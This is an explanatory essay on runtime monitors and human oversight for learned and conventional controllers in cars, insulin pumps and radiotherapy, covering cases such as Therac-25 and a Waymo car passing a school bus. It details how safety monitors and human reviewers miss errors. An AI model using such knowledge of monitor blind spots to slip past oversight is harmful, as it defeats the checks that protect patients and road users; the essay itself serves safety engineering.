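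In March 1986, an operator at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, typed the code for X-rays by mistake and corrected it to electrons within about eight seconds. The software was still setting the machine's magnets and missed the correction. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". It also incorrectly indicated an underdose, because the beam had overwhelmed the sensors that measured the dose. The operator resumed the treatment, and the machine fired again. Three weeks later the same error injured another patient at the clinic.

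The Therac-20 turned out to contain the same programming error, but there it had only blown fuses. Because the interlocks had protected patients, nobody had recognised the error as dangerous.

A different error caused the January 1987 overdose in Yakima, Washington. The program skipped its check of the turntable whenever a counter was at zero. The counter could hold only 256 values, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. An operator who pressed a button at that moment could start the beam with the turntable out of place.

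Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who published the standard investigation in 1993, found that AECL's safety analysis had left out software errors. Fixing each error after an accident did not protect against the next one, because the software check ran on the same computer and relied on the same data as the software it was meant to check. A mechanical interlock that sensed only whether the target was missing would have stopped both the Tyler and the Yakima overdoses, even if no one had thought of fast typing or a counter that rolls over. The eventual repairs included hardware that could shut off the beam independently.

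### A monitor with its own view of the road

A car's monitor has to be software that interprets sensor data, because a simple interlock can't detect a pedestrian in the way. To be independent, the monitor must work differently from the program it checks, so it can't be a second copy of that program.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) surveys four fatal crashes with published investigation reports. In three, the automation didn't detect what was ahead of the car. In the fourth, Uber's 2018 crash, it disregarded a pedestrian whose classification kept changing. The paper's monitor therefore uses conventional geometry to find groups of lidar points that rise from the road, without classifying them, because a car only needs to know that something is there to brake for it.

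This algorithm is simple enough to prove what it can detect. It always detects an object at distance x if the object's height y satisfies y ≥ kx + c, where k and c depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings, so more distant objects have to be taller. The car is therefore guaranteed to detect an obstacle in time to stop only up to a certain speed. For example, if the formula guarantees detection of a knee-high obstacle at up to 40 metres, and the car takes half a second to respond and brakes at 6 m/s², it can stop in time from about 19 m/s, or 69 km/h. Above that speed, the car relies on the learned detector to detect knee-high obstacles early enough.

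Perception Simplex is very conservative because it can't determine which lane an obstacle is in and can respond only by stopping. The learned software can usually identify the lanes, but safety standards have traditionally kept unverified information out of the monitor. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) works out when the monitor may use that information.

Under their condition, the monitor may use a learned output that neither feeds into the component being monitored nor comes from it. For example, a monitor that guards against missed obstacles may use lane detection. It may not use the image processing that supplies the obstacle detector, because one fault there could mislead both the detector and the monitor. It also may not use outputs calculated from the detector's results, because that would create a loop that their proof doesn't cover.

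They tested the design in a driving simulator, with stationary obstacles that the learned driver was made to miss, and ran each system ten times:

- With an obstacle in the car's own lane, the learned driver crashed every time on its own. It never crashed with either monitor, though it never finished the route either, because the runs ended when the car stopped.
- With an obstacle in the next lane, nothing crashed. The older monitor let the car finish once in ten runs, and the newer one seven times, because for an obstacle in a neighbouring lane it only released the throttle.

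The monitor can also send the obstacle's location to the planner so the planner can choose a new path before the monitor forces a stop. With this setup, the car completed 29 of 39 runs in a separate simulator.

The guarantee assumes that obstacles aren't moving towards the car's path, the sensors work and the lane detection is correct. Bansal and colleagues rightly argue that a car with bad lane detection is in danger anyway, as it would be with bad brakes, but the older monitor would still have braked for an undetected obstacle that the lane detector had wrongly placed in the next lane. They accept that the newer design is riskier when both functions fail. If every fault had an even chance of spreading at each step, their formulas would give a 50% chance of a wrong final command with the older monitor, 62.5% with the newer one and 75% with no monitor.

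How much this matters depends on how often both functions fail together. The condition prevents one function from feeding the other, but both could still fail from a common cause. In the experiment, a single end-to-end model produced both outputs using the same sensors, so one unfamiliar scene could plausibly make both wrong.

### How far behind is far enough

A car that detects everything correctly still needs a rule for how close it may get. In 2017 three researchers at Mobileye, which makes driving systems, proposed a set of such rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017). RSS doesn't promise that a car will never be in a crash, since a car hemmed in on a motorway can't stop others from driving into it. The aim is that it should never cause one. The minimum following distance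 is:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

- d is the smallest safe gap between the two cars, in metres. If the formula gives a negative number, d is zero.
- v is the speed of the rear car, which has to keep the distance, and w is the speed of the car in front.
- ρ (rho) is the response time, the longest the rear car may take to start braking.
- a is the hardest the rear car might accelerate during that time.
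- b is the weakest braking the rear car will then apply.
- B is the strongest braking the front car might apply.

The formula describes the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can just as the rear car is speeding up, and the rear car then brakes only as hard as it is required to. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers before it stops.

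If two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the rear car covers 10.4 metres and reaches 21.5 m/s before braking. It then needs 21.5²/8, or 57.8 metres, to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16, or 25 metres. The gap must therefore be at least 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres, slightly more than the 40 metres given by the two-second rule.

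If the gap becomes too small, the rear car must respond within ρ and then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will never hit the car in front, as long as the assumptions hold. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes how RSS fits into Simplex. The learned driver keeps control while the gap exceeds d, and a simple braking controller takes over otherwise.

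The answer depends heavily on the assumed values. Each row below changes only what it mentions.

| Assumption | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| As above | 43 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 24 m |
| Rear car brakes at 3 m/s² | 62 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 48 m |
| Front car could stop instantly | 68 m |
| Response takes 1 second | 63 m |
| Slippery road halves both cars' braking | 76 m |

A carmaker can test b on its own car, but it has to guess B, which is how hard the car in front might brake. The only completely safe guess is that the car in front could stop instantly, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject it because traffic couldn't flow normally. They want regulators to set reasonable values. Choosing B means deciding how rare very hard braking must be for the rule to ignore it.

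If an assumption is wrong, the proof no longer applies. Suppose the car keeps its 43-metre gap, but its worn brakes slow it at only 3 m/s² instead of the 4 m/s² the formula assumed. In the worst case, it will hit the stopped car in front at about 39 km/h. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, list many things that can weaken braking, including overheated or wet brakes, worn tyres, a downhill slope, and a bend that uses up some of the tyres' grip. A car that always assumed the worst of all these would be one that nobody wanted to ride in. They suggest dividing the operating conditions into small sets, each with its own limits. The remaining uncertainty is then whether the car has correctly identified which set it is in.

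They also found a mistake in the formula, which compares where the two cars stop but ignores whether they collide before then. If the rear car can brake at 8 m/s² and the front car at only 4, with the other values as before, the formula gives a safe gap of zero. But the rear car closes in by about 2.4 metres before its better brakes take effect, so it would hit the front car even though its calculated stopping point is behind it. The original proof is sound because it assumes that the rear car has the weaker brakes, but an engineer who copied the formula into a car without that condition would have a faulty check.

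The rule also assumes that perception is accurate. If the front car is doing 15 m/s but the sensors report 20, the monitor will accept a gap of 43 metres when the safe gap is 54. If the car doesn't detect the vehicle ahead, it has no w to put into the formula, and *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that compliance with the rule is then not guaranteed. An RSS check that gets its list of objects from the learned model can catch a bad driving decision, but it can't catch the model's failure to detect a truck.

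*VLM-CASE* (2026) adjusts the limit to the surroundings. A vision-language model assesses the road surface and visibility. The formula then lowers b on a slippery road and adds a margin that grows as visibility worsens. This should be better than one fixed value for all weather, but it lets a learned model influence a limit meant to contain learned software. Allowing the model only to lengthen the gap from a cautious default would be safer, because a wrong report of a dry road could not shorten the gap below that default.

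### Limits on a dose of insulin

Commercial insulin pumps use conventional controllers, but the same kinds of limit would work with a learned one. The table follows an invented patient who normally gets 0.9 units of background insulin an hour, or 0.075 units every five minutes. The pump caps each five-minute dose at 0.3 units and suspends delivery if it predicts a glucose level below 70 mg/dL in half an hour. For simplicity, the prediction extends the present trend. Real controllers also account for meals and for insulin still working.

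| Sensor reading (mg/dL) | Predicted in 30 minutes | Proposed dose (units) | What the limits do | Delivered (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, rising 1 a minute | 230 | 0.50 | Cap the dose | 0.30 |
| 150, steady | 150 | 0.10 | Nothing | 0.10 |
| 115, falling 2 a minute | 55 | 0.05 | Suspend delivery | 0 |
| None for 20 minutes | None | None | Return to the preset dose | 0.075 |

A pump needs a limit on total insulin over a longer period as well as a cap on each dose, because a sensor stuck on a high reading could cause an overdose without any one dose looking wrong. Twelve doses of 0.3 units in an hour add up to 3.6 units, 2.7 more than the background dose. If each unit lowers this patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, the extra insulin would eventually lower it by 135, from 200 to 65. Control-IQ, for instance, gives at most one automatic correction dose an hour, of no more than 6 units, and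 stops background insulin when it predicts glucose below 70 in 30 minutes, according to its maker's user guide.

Suspending an insulin pump is a weaker fallback than braking a car, because the pump can't take back insulin it has already delivered. If a patient's glucose is 130 and two units more insulin than the body needs are still working, glucose will fall towards 30 even with the pump switched off, and the patient will need sugar to stop the fall. In Simplex terms, the patient has already left the recoverable region. The check therefore has to count the insulin already delivered and switch off the pump while doing so is still enough to keep the patient safe.

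Phan and colleagues built such a check for a simulated patient. It blocked any dose after which glucose would fall to 4 mmol/L (72 mg/dL) or lower even with the pump turned off. They deliberately used a poorly trained neural network, and the check blocked doses in 250 of the first 400 runs. The network kept learning from its blocked doses, and the check blocked none in the remaining 9,600 runs. The patient was a fairly simple mathematical model, and their definition of safety covered only low glucose. For a real patient, hours without insulin can lead to ketoacidosis, so a safeguard that wrongly stops delivery can also be dangerous.

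A doctor chooses the preset dose for an ordinary day, so if the sensor stops sending readings while glucose is falling, the patient still gets insulin they don't need. In this situation, the Omnipod 5 treats the preset dose as a maximum and can give less. No fallback is right for every patient at every moment, so an alarm has to alert someone who can do a finger-prick test.

IEC 60601-1-10, a standard first published in 2007, covers closed-loop medical devices, whose controllers measure something in the patient's body and adjust treatment to control it. The maker has to describe the whole loop in advance, including how the patient responds, and test how the controller recovers from a disturbance, for example how far it overshoots the target and how long it takes to settle. The maker also has to define a fallback mode and how the device enters it.

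The FDA's nonbinding guidance of September 2023 on such devices covers similar topics but gives more attention to people. For example, it warns that clinicians may become complacent or lose track of the patient's condition while a device adjusts treatment. A fallback that returns control to a clinician works only if that clinician can quickly see what the machine has been doing. Both documents apply to learned and conventional controllers.

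### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

All the limits so far depend on meaningful sensor data. Another kind of monitor looks for signs that the learned model may be unreliable. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compares three such monitors on a model that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. The first uses fixed rules to check the operating conditions, such as whether the aircraft is at a normal angle to the runway. The second compares the picture with the training pictures, using brightness, saturation and two measures of detail. The third looks for patterns inside the model that differ from those it produces when it is right.

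Dario and colleagues score a monitor by its effect on the final result, counting the wrong outputs it catches, the wrong outputs it misses, and the good outputs it rejects. Out of every 1,000 ordinary test pictures, the model got 202 wrong. Together, the three monitors caught 97 of these errors and missed 105, but they also rejected 311 pictures the model had handled correctly. The monitor that looked inside the model had the best ratio of errors caught to false alarms, at 40 to 66. The other two each caught slightly more errors but raised more than twice as many false alarms. They say these rates aren't good enough for a safety-critical system.

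The monitors' results on damaged pictures varied a lot. With heavy noise, the model got 816 of 1,000 wrong. The monitor that compared pictures caught all 816, but only by rejecting every picture, including the 184 the model got right. The monitor inside the model caught only 47, presumably because the noise also distorted the signals the monitor was reading. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, the model got 386 wrong and the comparing monitor caught only 60, so the model can misread a picture even when its brightness and detail are normal.

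When developers make such a monitor stricter, it misses fewer errors but raises more false alarms. The harm from a false alarm depends on the fallback. In SMIRK, a rejected image meant no braking, so false alarms led to missed pedestrians. In a driverless car that stops whenever its monitor rejects an image, a false alarm causes unnecessary braking, perhaps with a lorry close behind.

Even a tiny error rate can cause frequent false alarms. A monitor that checks ten images a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so if it wrongly rejects one good image in 100,000, the car will stop for no reason about once every three hours. Requiring three alarms in a row would prevent many of these stops, but it would delay braking by 0.2 seconds when the danger is real, and a car at 20 m/s travels 4 metres in that time. It would help less if the false alarms had a lasting cause, such as low sun, because several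 would then usually occur in a row.

The response can also depend on the monitor's confidence level. Slowing down after a single odd image delays the car by a few seconds and shortens the braking distance if the next image confirms the danger. The system can tolerate far more false alarms if most of them only release the throttle.

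## Human approval of a single action

A runtime monitor can stop a driverless car in front of something unfamiliar, but the car often then needs a person's approval to start moving again. Human approval works when waiting is fairly safe, as it is for a stationary car, but it suits fast, delicate actions less well. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook chapter on medical devices, gives the example of an eye surgery robot that learns, which may be safer without real-time human control.

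How much an approval protects anyone depends on five details:

- What triggers the request. If software decides when to ask, nobody reviews the mistakes it makes confidently.
- What the person sees. A reviewer who sees only what the software's own sensors recorded can miss whatever they missed.
- How long the person has. A short deadline encourages a reflex yes.
- What happens if nobody answers. Usually the action shouldn't go ahead, though doing nothing can also cause harm.
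- Whether software can still block the action after a wrong yes.

### Lane changes that wait for the driver

Some driver assistance systems offer to change lanes and wait for the driver to agree. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the international rule for approving such systems, calls this a driver-confirmed manoeuvre. The system may propose a manoeuvre only for a justifiable reason, and must show the driver a visual signal. It must not start the manoeuvre if the driver doesn't confirm, or if the car is currently warning the driver to pay attention.

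A yes from the driver isn't final either. The system must still hold back if something obstructs the path, if the reason for the manoeuvre has gone, or if the car couldn't settle into stable driving afterwards. For a lane change it must also allow for traffic behind. A car coming up in the next lane should not have to brake harder than 3 m/s², or end up closer than the distance the lane-changing car covers in one second. If the other driver starts braking 0.4 seconds into the manoeuvre, which is the figure the regulation uses when the sensors have had a clear view of that car, the smallest acceptable gap in metres is:

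d = 0.4(w − v) + (w − v)²/6 + v

Here v is the speed of the car changing lanes and w is the speed of the car behind, both in metres per second. If the first car is travelling at 100 km/h and the second at 130 km/h, the gap must be at least about 43 metres. If the driver glances in the mirror and mistakenly approves a gap of 30 metres, the software can measure the gap and block the lane change.

Radar measures closing speed better than a driver looking in a mirror, but the driver may understand why a police officer ahead is waving and can see the road without relying on the car's cameras. The regulation requires that the driver have "sufficient time" to confirm but doesn't specify how long, and the maker has to explain its choice of timing to the approval authority.

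### Confirming a dose of insulin

Automated insulin systems adjust background insulin without the wearer's approval, but most calculate a meal dose and wait for the wearer to confirm it. The wearer enters the grams of carbohydrate in the meal, and a conventional calculator divides them by a personal ratio, so a 60-gram meal at 10 grams per unit needs 6 units. The calculator then adds insulin if glucose is already high and usually subtracts for insulin still active from earlier doses. If the wearer never confirms the dose, the pump doesn't deliver it and glucose rises, which does less immediate harm than a large overdose.

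The person confirming the dose also supplied the figures used to calculate it, so a dose based on a bad estimate will still look right to them.

The interface can also undermine the confirmation. In late 2023, Insulet recalled the Omnipod 5's Android app, which is conventional software, because it dropped the decimal point if that was the first character a wearer typed when changing a dose. Someone who typed ".5" would have asked for 5 units, though "0.5" worked properly. For the invented patient in the previous section, whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL for each unit, the extra 4.5 units would eventually lower it by 225 mg/dL. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class.

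The wearer still had to confirm the dose, and presumably the screen showed the wrong number. But people who have just typed a number tend to see the one they meant to type. A fixed maximum would rarely have helped, because 5 units is an ordinary meal dose for many adults. A better check would have compared the new dose with the calculator's suggestion. If a wearer tries to reduce a suggested 0.7 units to .5 and ends up with 5, the new dose is about seven times the suggestion, and the app could reasonably ask them to type it again.

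### Approving a plan while the patient waits

In same-day adaptive radiotherapy, clinicians adjust the treatment plan to the patient's anatomy just before each session, because organs such as the bladder and bowel change shape from day to day. One commercial system, Varian's Ethos, works roughly like this:

1. With the patient lying on the treatment couch, the machine takes a scan.
2. A learned model outlines the organs that most affect the position of the target. A clinician checks and corrects these outlines, which radiotherapists call contours.
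3. The software uses them to place the outline of the target, and the clinician checks that as well.
4. Physics software prepares two plans. One is the original plan recalculated for today's anatomy, and the other is a new plan fitted to it.
5. The clinician chooses a plan, a separate program recalculates the dose as a check, and treatment can begin.

This comes close to what Chiodo and colleagues call "involved interaction", in which person and machine pass the work back and forth, giving the person more chances to find a problem before the final output. It also has a decent fallback, since a clinician who distrusts the new plan can use the original or postpone the session.

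Clinicians have limited time to review a treatment plan made with Ethos. Sibolt, Andersson and colleagues reported in *Clinical implementation of artificial intelligence-driven cone-beam computed tomography-guided online adaptive radiotherapy in the pelvic region* (2021) that, for their first five patients at a Danish hospital, the median time from accepting the scan to starting treatment was 17.6 minutes. The bladder keeps filling during that time, so clinicians who review slowly end up with a plan for anatomy that has already changed, but they may miss an error if they hurry.

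The separate dose calculation can't detect a bad contour, because it uses the same contours. If the target outline leaves out one edge of the tumour, both programs will show that the plan covers the target, and the missing edge will get too little radiation. Software could compare today's outline with the previous session's and flag a sudden drop in volume. This should work for many tumours, which tend to change slowly, but a bladder's volume varies too much for a tight limit to be useful.

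### Advice for a driverless car

Remote assistance is information or advice that a distant person gives to a driverless vehicle, which still does the driving. Some of it amounts to approval. According to Motional's letter to the US Senate, its cars typically stop or slow right down before sending a request, and an agent then approves the car's proposed path or suggests another. Waymo's cars can keep driving while they wait, and its agents' tasks range from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a way around an obstacle. Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for about every 43 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

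Most of the public detail comes from an inquiry by Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, who wrote to seven companies on 3 February 2026. Their replies describe what vehicles do when a request for help goes unanswered or the connection is unstable. Aurora (2026) said its driverless trucks would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if they got no answer. A Motional car stays stopped, and the company may send someone out to it. Waymo's cars pull over if they can't keep a stable connection. Tesla is unusual in letting its operators drive a car directly as a last resort, at up to 10 mph.

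All seven companies told the senator that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice, but none would say how often the vehicles ask for advice. In its letter, Waymo calls the figure a trade secret and argues that the raw number means little, because the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers. That is a fair point about how much the cars depend on people, but finding out how often a car acts on a wrong answer would require the number of answers it used and how many of those were wrong.

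*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, emphasizes network delay. Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and no federal standard sets a limit. Delay matters a great deal when an agent drives a car remotely, but when the agent is advising a stationary car, the time spent looking at the scene probably matters more than delay. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time, and the second measure rewards quick answers. It also suspends agents immediately after a mistake until they have retrained, but only if somebody notices the mistake.

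The original versions of the UN's new rules for driverless systems did not address remote assistance, and in May 2026 the working group behind them added it to its list of such gaps, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A British paper in October distinguished remote assistance from three other kinds of remote support: switching the system off, monitoring a fleet, and driving remotely. The paper also raised the possibility of new requirements for how a vehicle behaves when expected support doesn't arrive, GlobalAutoRegs reports. In the United States, NHTSA may devote a chapter of its voluntary guidance to remote assistance.

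### The school bus in Austin

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives the preliminary facts of a case in which a remote person answered an automated vehicle's question incorrectly. The NTSB investigates accidents but doesn't regulate anyone.

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. It was heading west in the right lane, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no divider, so Texas law also required oncoming traffic to stop. The weather was clear and the road dry. An empty Waymo car heading east in the left lane was the first vehicle to stop.

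Three cars then drove past the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo car had sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus on the Waymo car's side of the road. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none hit anyone.

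NTSB has not determined a probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months and warns against guessing at the cause before then. Waymo had already recalled its software over school buses in December 2025, and NHTSA is reviewing whether the fix was adequate, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Even without a probable cause, the published sequence of events is enough to compare with the five parts of an approval.

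The trigger worked, because the car stopped when several human drivers didn't and its query was about the right thing. The car had nobody inside and could have waited for the bus to leave, so time shouldn't have been a problem.

The human answer was wrong, and NTSB hasn't said why. The agent may have had a poor view of the bus or may have glanced at it too quickly. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection caused the error. This seems unlikely, because the median one-way delay from Waymo's American centres is about 150 milliseconds, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), and a stopped bus with its arms out would look the same after that delay. An unusually long delay could still have mattered.

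The wording of the prompt may have contributed. It combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. A "No" could mean that the vehicle was something else, that its signals were off, or that the agent couldn't see any. The agent was also answering a factual question, but the car moved off after the "No", so the answer in effect gave it permission to go. An agent asked to approve "pass this bus now" might have looked more carefully.

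Other drivers were illegally passing the bus, which may also have led the software or the agent to treat the bus as not loading. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that this traffic prompted the car's question, while NTSB gives only the order of events.

The last safeguard, blocking a wrong answer, also failed to stop the car. Waymo says its cars can reject an agent's suggestion, and in its published example, a car delays a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it. That kind of check looks for collisions. Nothing in NTSB's account suggests that anything was blocking the Waymo car's lane in Austin, so a collision check would not have stopped the car. The car had also asked for help with the fact in question, so its own perception was a weak basis for overruling the reply. Markey's office argues that the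 incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances. That seems right as far as traffic law goes, but the incident doesn't show whether the car would have braked for a child stepping out.

A second check could have been quite simple:

- Software could treat the two answers differently, so that one agent can keep the car waiting but two must agree before it passes a possible school bus.
- The car could look again as it pulls away. The stop arms were still out, and its view of them may well have improved as it got closer.
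- Waymo could compare the car's position with those of the buses. Koopman mentions that tracking software for school buses already exists.

All of these would make some cars wait behind buses that have finished loading, which is a small drawback. Koopman also notes that the school district had asked Waymo to stop operating during school bus hours and that Waymo refused. Pausing during those hours would have avoided the problem without relying on anyone's answer.

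### Why people miss rare errors

Suppose a company's vehicles send 10,000 requests a day and reviewers should refuse 1% of them, or 100. The table shows the results at different miss rates, assuming for simplicity that reviewers never refuse a good request.

| Bad requests that reviewers miss | Wrong approvals a day | Share of all decisions that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 99.98% |
| 20% | 20 | 99.8% |
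| 30% | 30 | 99.7% |
| 100% (they approve everything) | 100 | 99% |

A manager who looks only at the last column could easily miss the difference between good and bad reviewers, because even a reviewer who never reads the requests is right 99% of the time.

The miss rate is likely to be nearer 20% than 2%, because people often miss things they rarely find. If 70 agents shared these invented requests around the clock, each would handle about six an hour and would see one that should be refused about once every 17 hours on duty, or every second shift. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for a tool among other objects in a picture. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the pictures did, partly because they gave up looking sooner.

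Improving the software can make its reviewers worse at catching errors. In their simulated sessions, Sibolt and colleagues found that more than 75% of the AI's contours needed little or no editing, which left enough bad ones to keep a clinician in practice. Suppose 20 in every 100 plans contain a serious error and clinicians catch 95% of them, so 1 bad plan per 100 reaches patients. If a better model makes only 2 serious errors per 100 plans, but clinicians who have come to trust it catch only 70% of them, 0.6 bad plans per 100 still get through. A 90% drop in serious errors would then reduce the number of bad plans reaching patients by only 40%.

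A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers have the same blind spots. Suppose one reviewer misses 20 of the 100 bad requests. If a second reviewer independently misses 20% of those, only 4 get through. But if the first reviewer missed 10 of the 20 because the camera didn't show the problem, the second will miss the same 10, plus about 2 of the others, for a total of about 12 wrong approvals a day. Giving the second reviewer a different camera angle, or a map of where the school buses are, would probably help more than having both watch the same video.

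Companies can measure the miss rate by planting requests that they know are bad. If they plant 50, a reviewer who misses 2% will let through about one, and a reviewer who misses 20% will let through about ten. A random audit of 200 real requests would include only about two bad ones, too few to distinguish the two reviewers. Airport security services insert fake weapons into the X-ray images that screeners check, a practice that also makes targets less rare. Waymo already trains its agents on recordings of real events, so it could presumably test them in a similar way without sending their answers to any car.

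### Experiments with wrong suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when there is evidence against it. It doesn't obviously explain what happened in Austin, where the prompt suggested there was a bus with active signals and the agent said there wasn't. It is more of a concern when a reviewer starts from a finished contour or a proposed dose.

The cleanest test of a wrong suggestion's effect has the same people judge the same cases with and without it. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists, and if so, what can we do about it?* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays on four occasions and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up scan. They had no AI results the first time, but in later sessions they saw results that supposedly came from an AI, 12 of which the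 researchers had made wrong. For patients who needed a scan but whom the pretend AI had cleared, the radiologists' miss rate rose from 2.7% without AI to as much as 33%. It was about 21% in a session where the X-rays also had boxes around anything marked as suspicious. Only four X-rays showed patients who had been wrongly cleared, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the increase is large.

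Experienced reviewers are better at resisting an AI's wrong suggestions, but they still often make mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 test cases. The least experienced readers chose the right category 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

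A more recent study of dosing, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), had a much better result. It put doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin as the patient and an experimenter as the nurse. The doctors chose doses of two treatments for sepsis, saw an AI's recommendation, and could then change the doses. They rejected 92% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Eye-tracking glasses showed that they looked more at the unsafe recommendations, but they didn't go back to the patient's chart or monitor to find out what was wrong.

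Part of the difference may come from when clinicians saw the AI's suggestion. The doctors in Festor's study chose a dose before they saw the AI's, so an unsafe dose stood out against their own. The radiologists in the mammography study saw the AI's suggestion while they were still deciding. A wildly wrong dose is also easier to spot than a contour that is off by a few millimetres. Clinics could have the clinician outline one or two slices of the scan before the AI's contours appear, though this would take time while the bladder is filling.

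None of these experiments measured the miss rate of a remote agent or of a clinician checking contours during adaptive radiotherapy. The experiments also included far more errors than most reviewers would meet at work (30% of the test cases in the mammography study), so they may understate how often people miss rare ones. But a doctor with a real patient may take more care than a volunteer in an experiment. Even the 8% of unsafe doses that the doctors in Festor's study didn't reject would mean 8 wrong approvals a day in the invented example.

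### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system safely. These measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

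The article doesn't require a person to approve each action, so supervision may be enough. It sets no minimum review time, no maximum miss rate and no duty to test reviewers with planted errors. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, the article does require two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. The Act has no such rule for a radiotherapy plan or an insulin dose.

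Chiodo and colleagues criticise the Act for considering only some of the ways to involve a person, and warn that the law can make that person a scapegoat for failures they couldn't have prevented. The Austin agent could be an example if the screen didn't show the stop arms. In that case, retraining the agent wouldn't fix the fault, and the next agent would face it too.

The duty concerning automation bias may also achieve less than it seems to. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult a chatbot's recommendations. For half the doctors, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases.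 Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the doctors whose recommendations were all sound.

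## Human supervision of a system that acts without asking

A human supervisor watches a system that steers, doses or cuts without asking, and has to notice problems without the prompt that a person approving each action would get. Whether this supervision is an effective check depends largely on how much time the supervisor needs to step in and how much time is available.

### From noticing to braking

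Suppose a car with driver assistance is travelling at 130 km/h on a motorway, and its software hasn't detected a van standing in the lane ahead. The driver has to notice the van, realise that the car won't brake for it, decide whether to brake or change lanes, and then act. The second step hardly exists in ordinary driving, where someone who sees a stopped van simply brakes. A driver supervising the car tends to give it a moment to react first, because it usually does, and the car travels about 36 metres during each second of waiting. In that time, the driver can't tell whether the car will brake late or not at all.

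Researchers usually measure takeover time in a driving simulator, timing how long drivers take to steer, brake or switch the automation off after the car sounds a request. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds, with averages in single experiments ranging from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers were quicker in urgent situations and slower with a phone in their hands. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people to take over at 70 mph when nothing was wrong. The median was 4.6 seconds for people who had only been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for people who had been reading, and the slowest takeover took nearly 26 seconds.

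The table applies these times to the van, assuming that the driver then brakes at 6 m/s², which takes another 109 metres.

| Takeover time | Metres before braking starts | Metres to a stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 s (average of 129 studies) | 98 | 206 |
| 4.6 s (median, watching the road) | 166 | 275 |
| 6.1 s (median, reading) | 220 | 329 |
| 26 s (slowest driver) | 939 | 1,048 |

The last row is a bit unfair to supervisors, since that driver had no reason to hurry. The other rows probably understate how long supervisors would take, because the people in these studies heard a request to take over, and software that hasn't detected the van can't send one. The measured times also end when the driver first touches the controls, but Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to fully steady their steering again.

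If the van comes into view five seconds ahead, a driver who needs 2.7 seconds to start braking has 83 metres left to brake and will hit it at about 63 km/h. Swerving might prevent the collision if the next lane is free.

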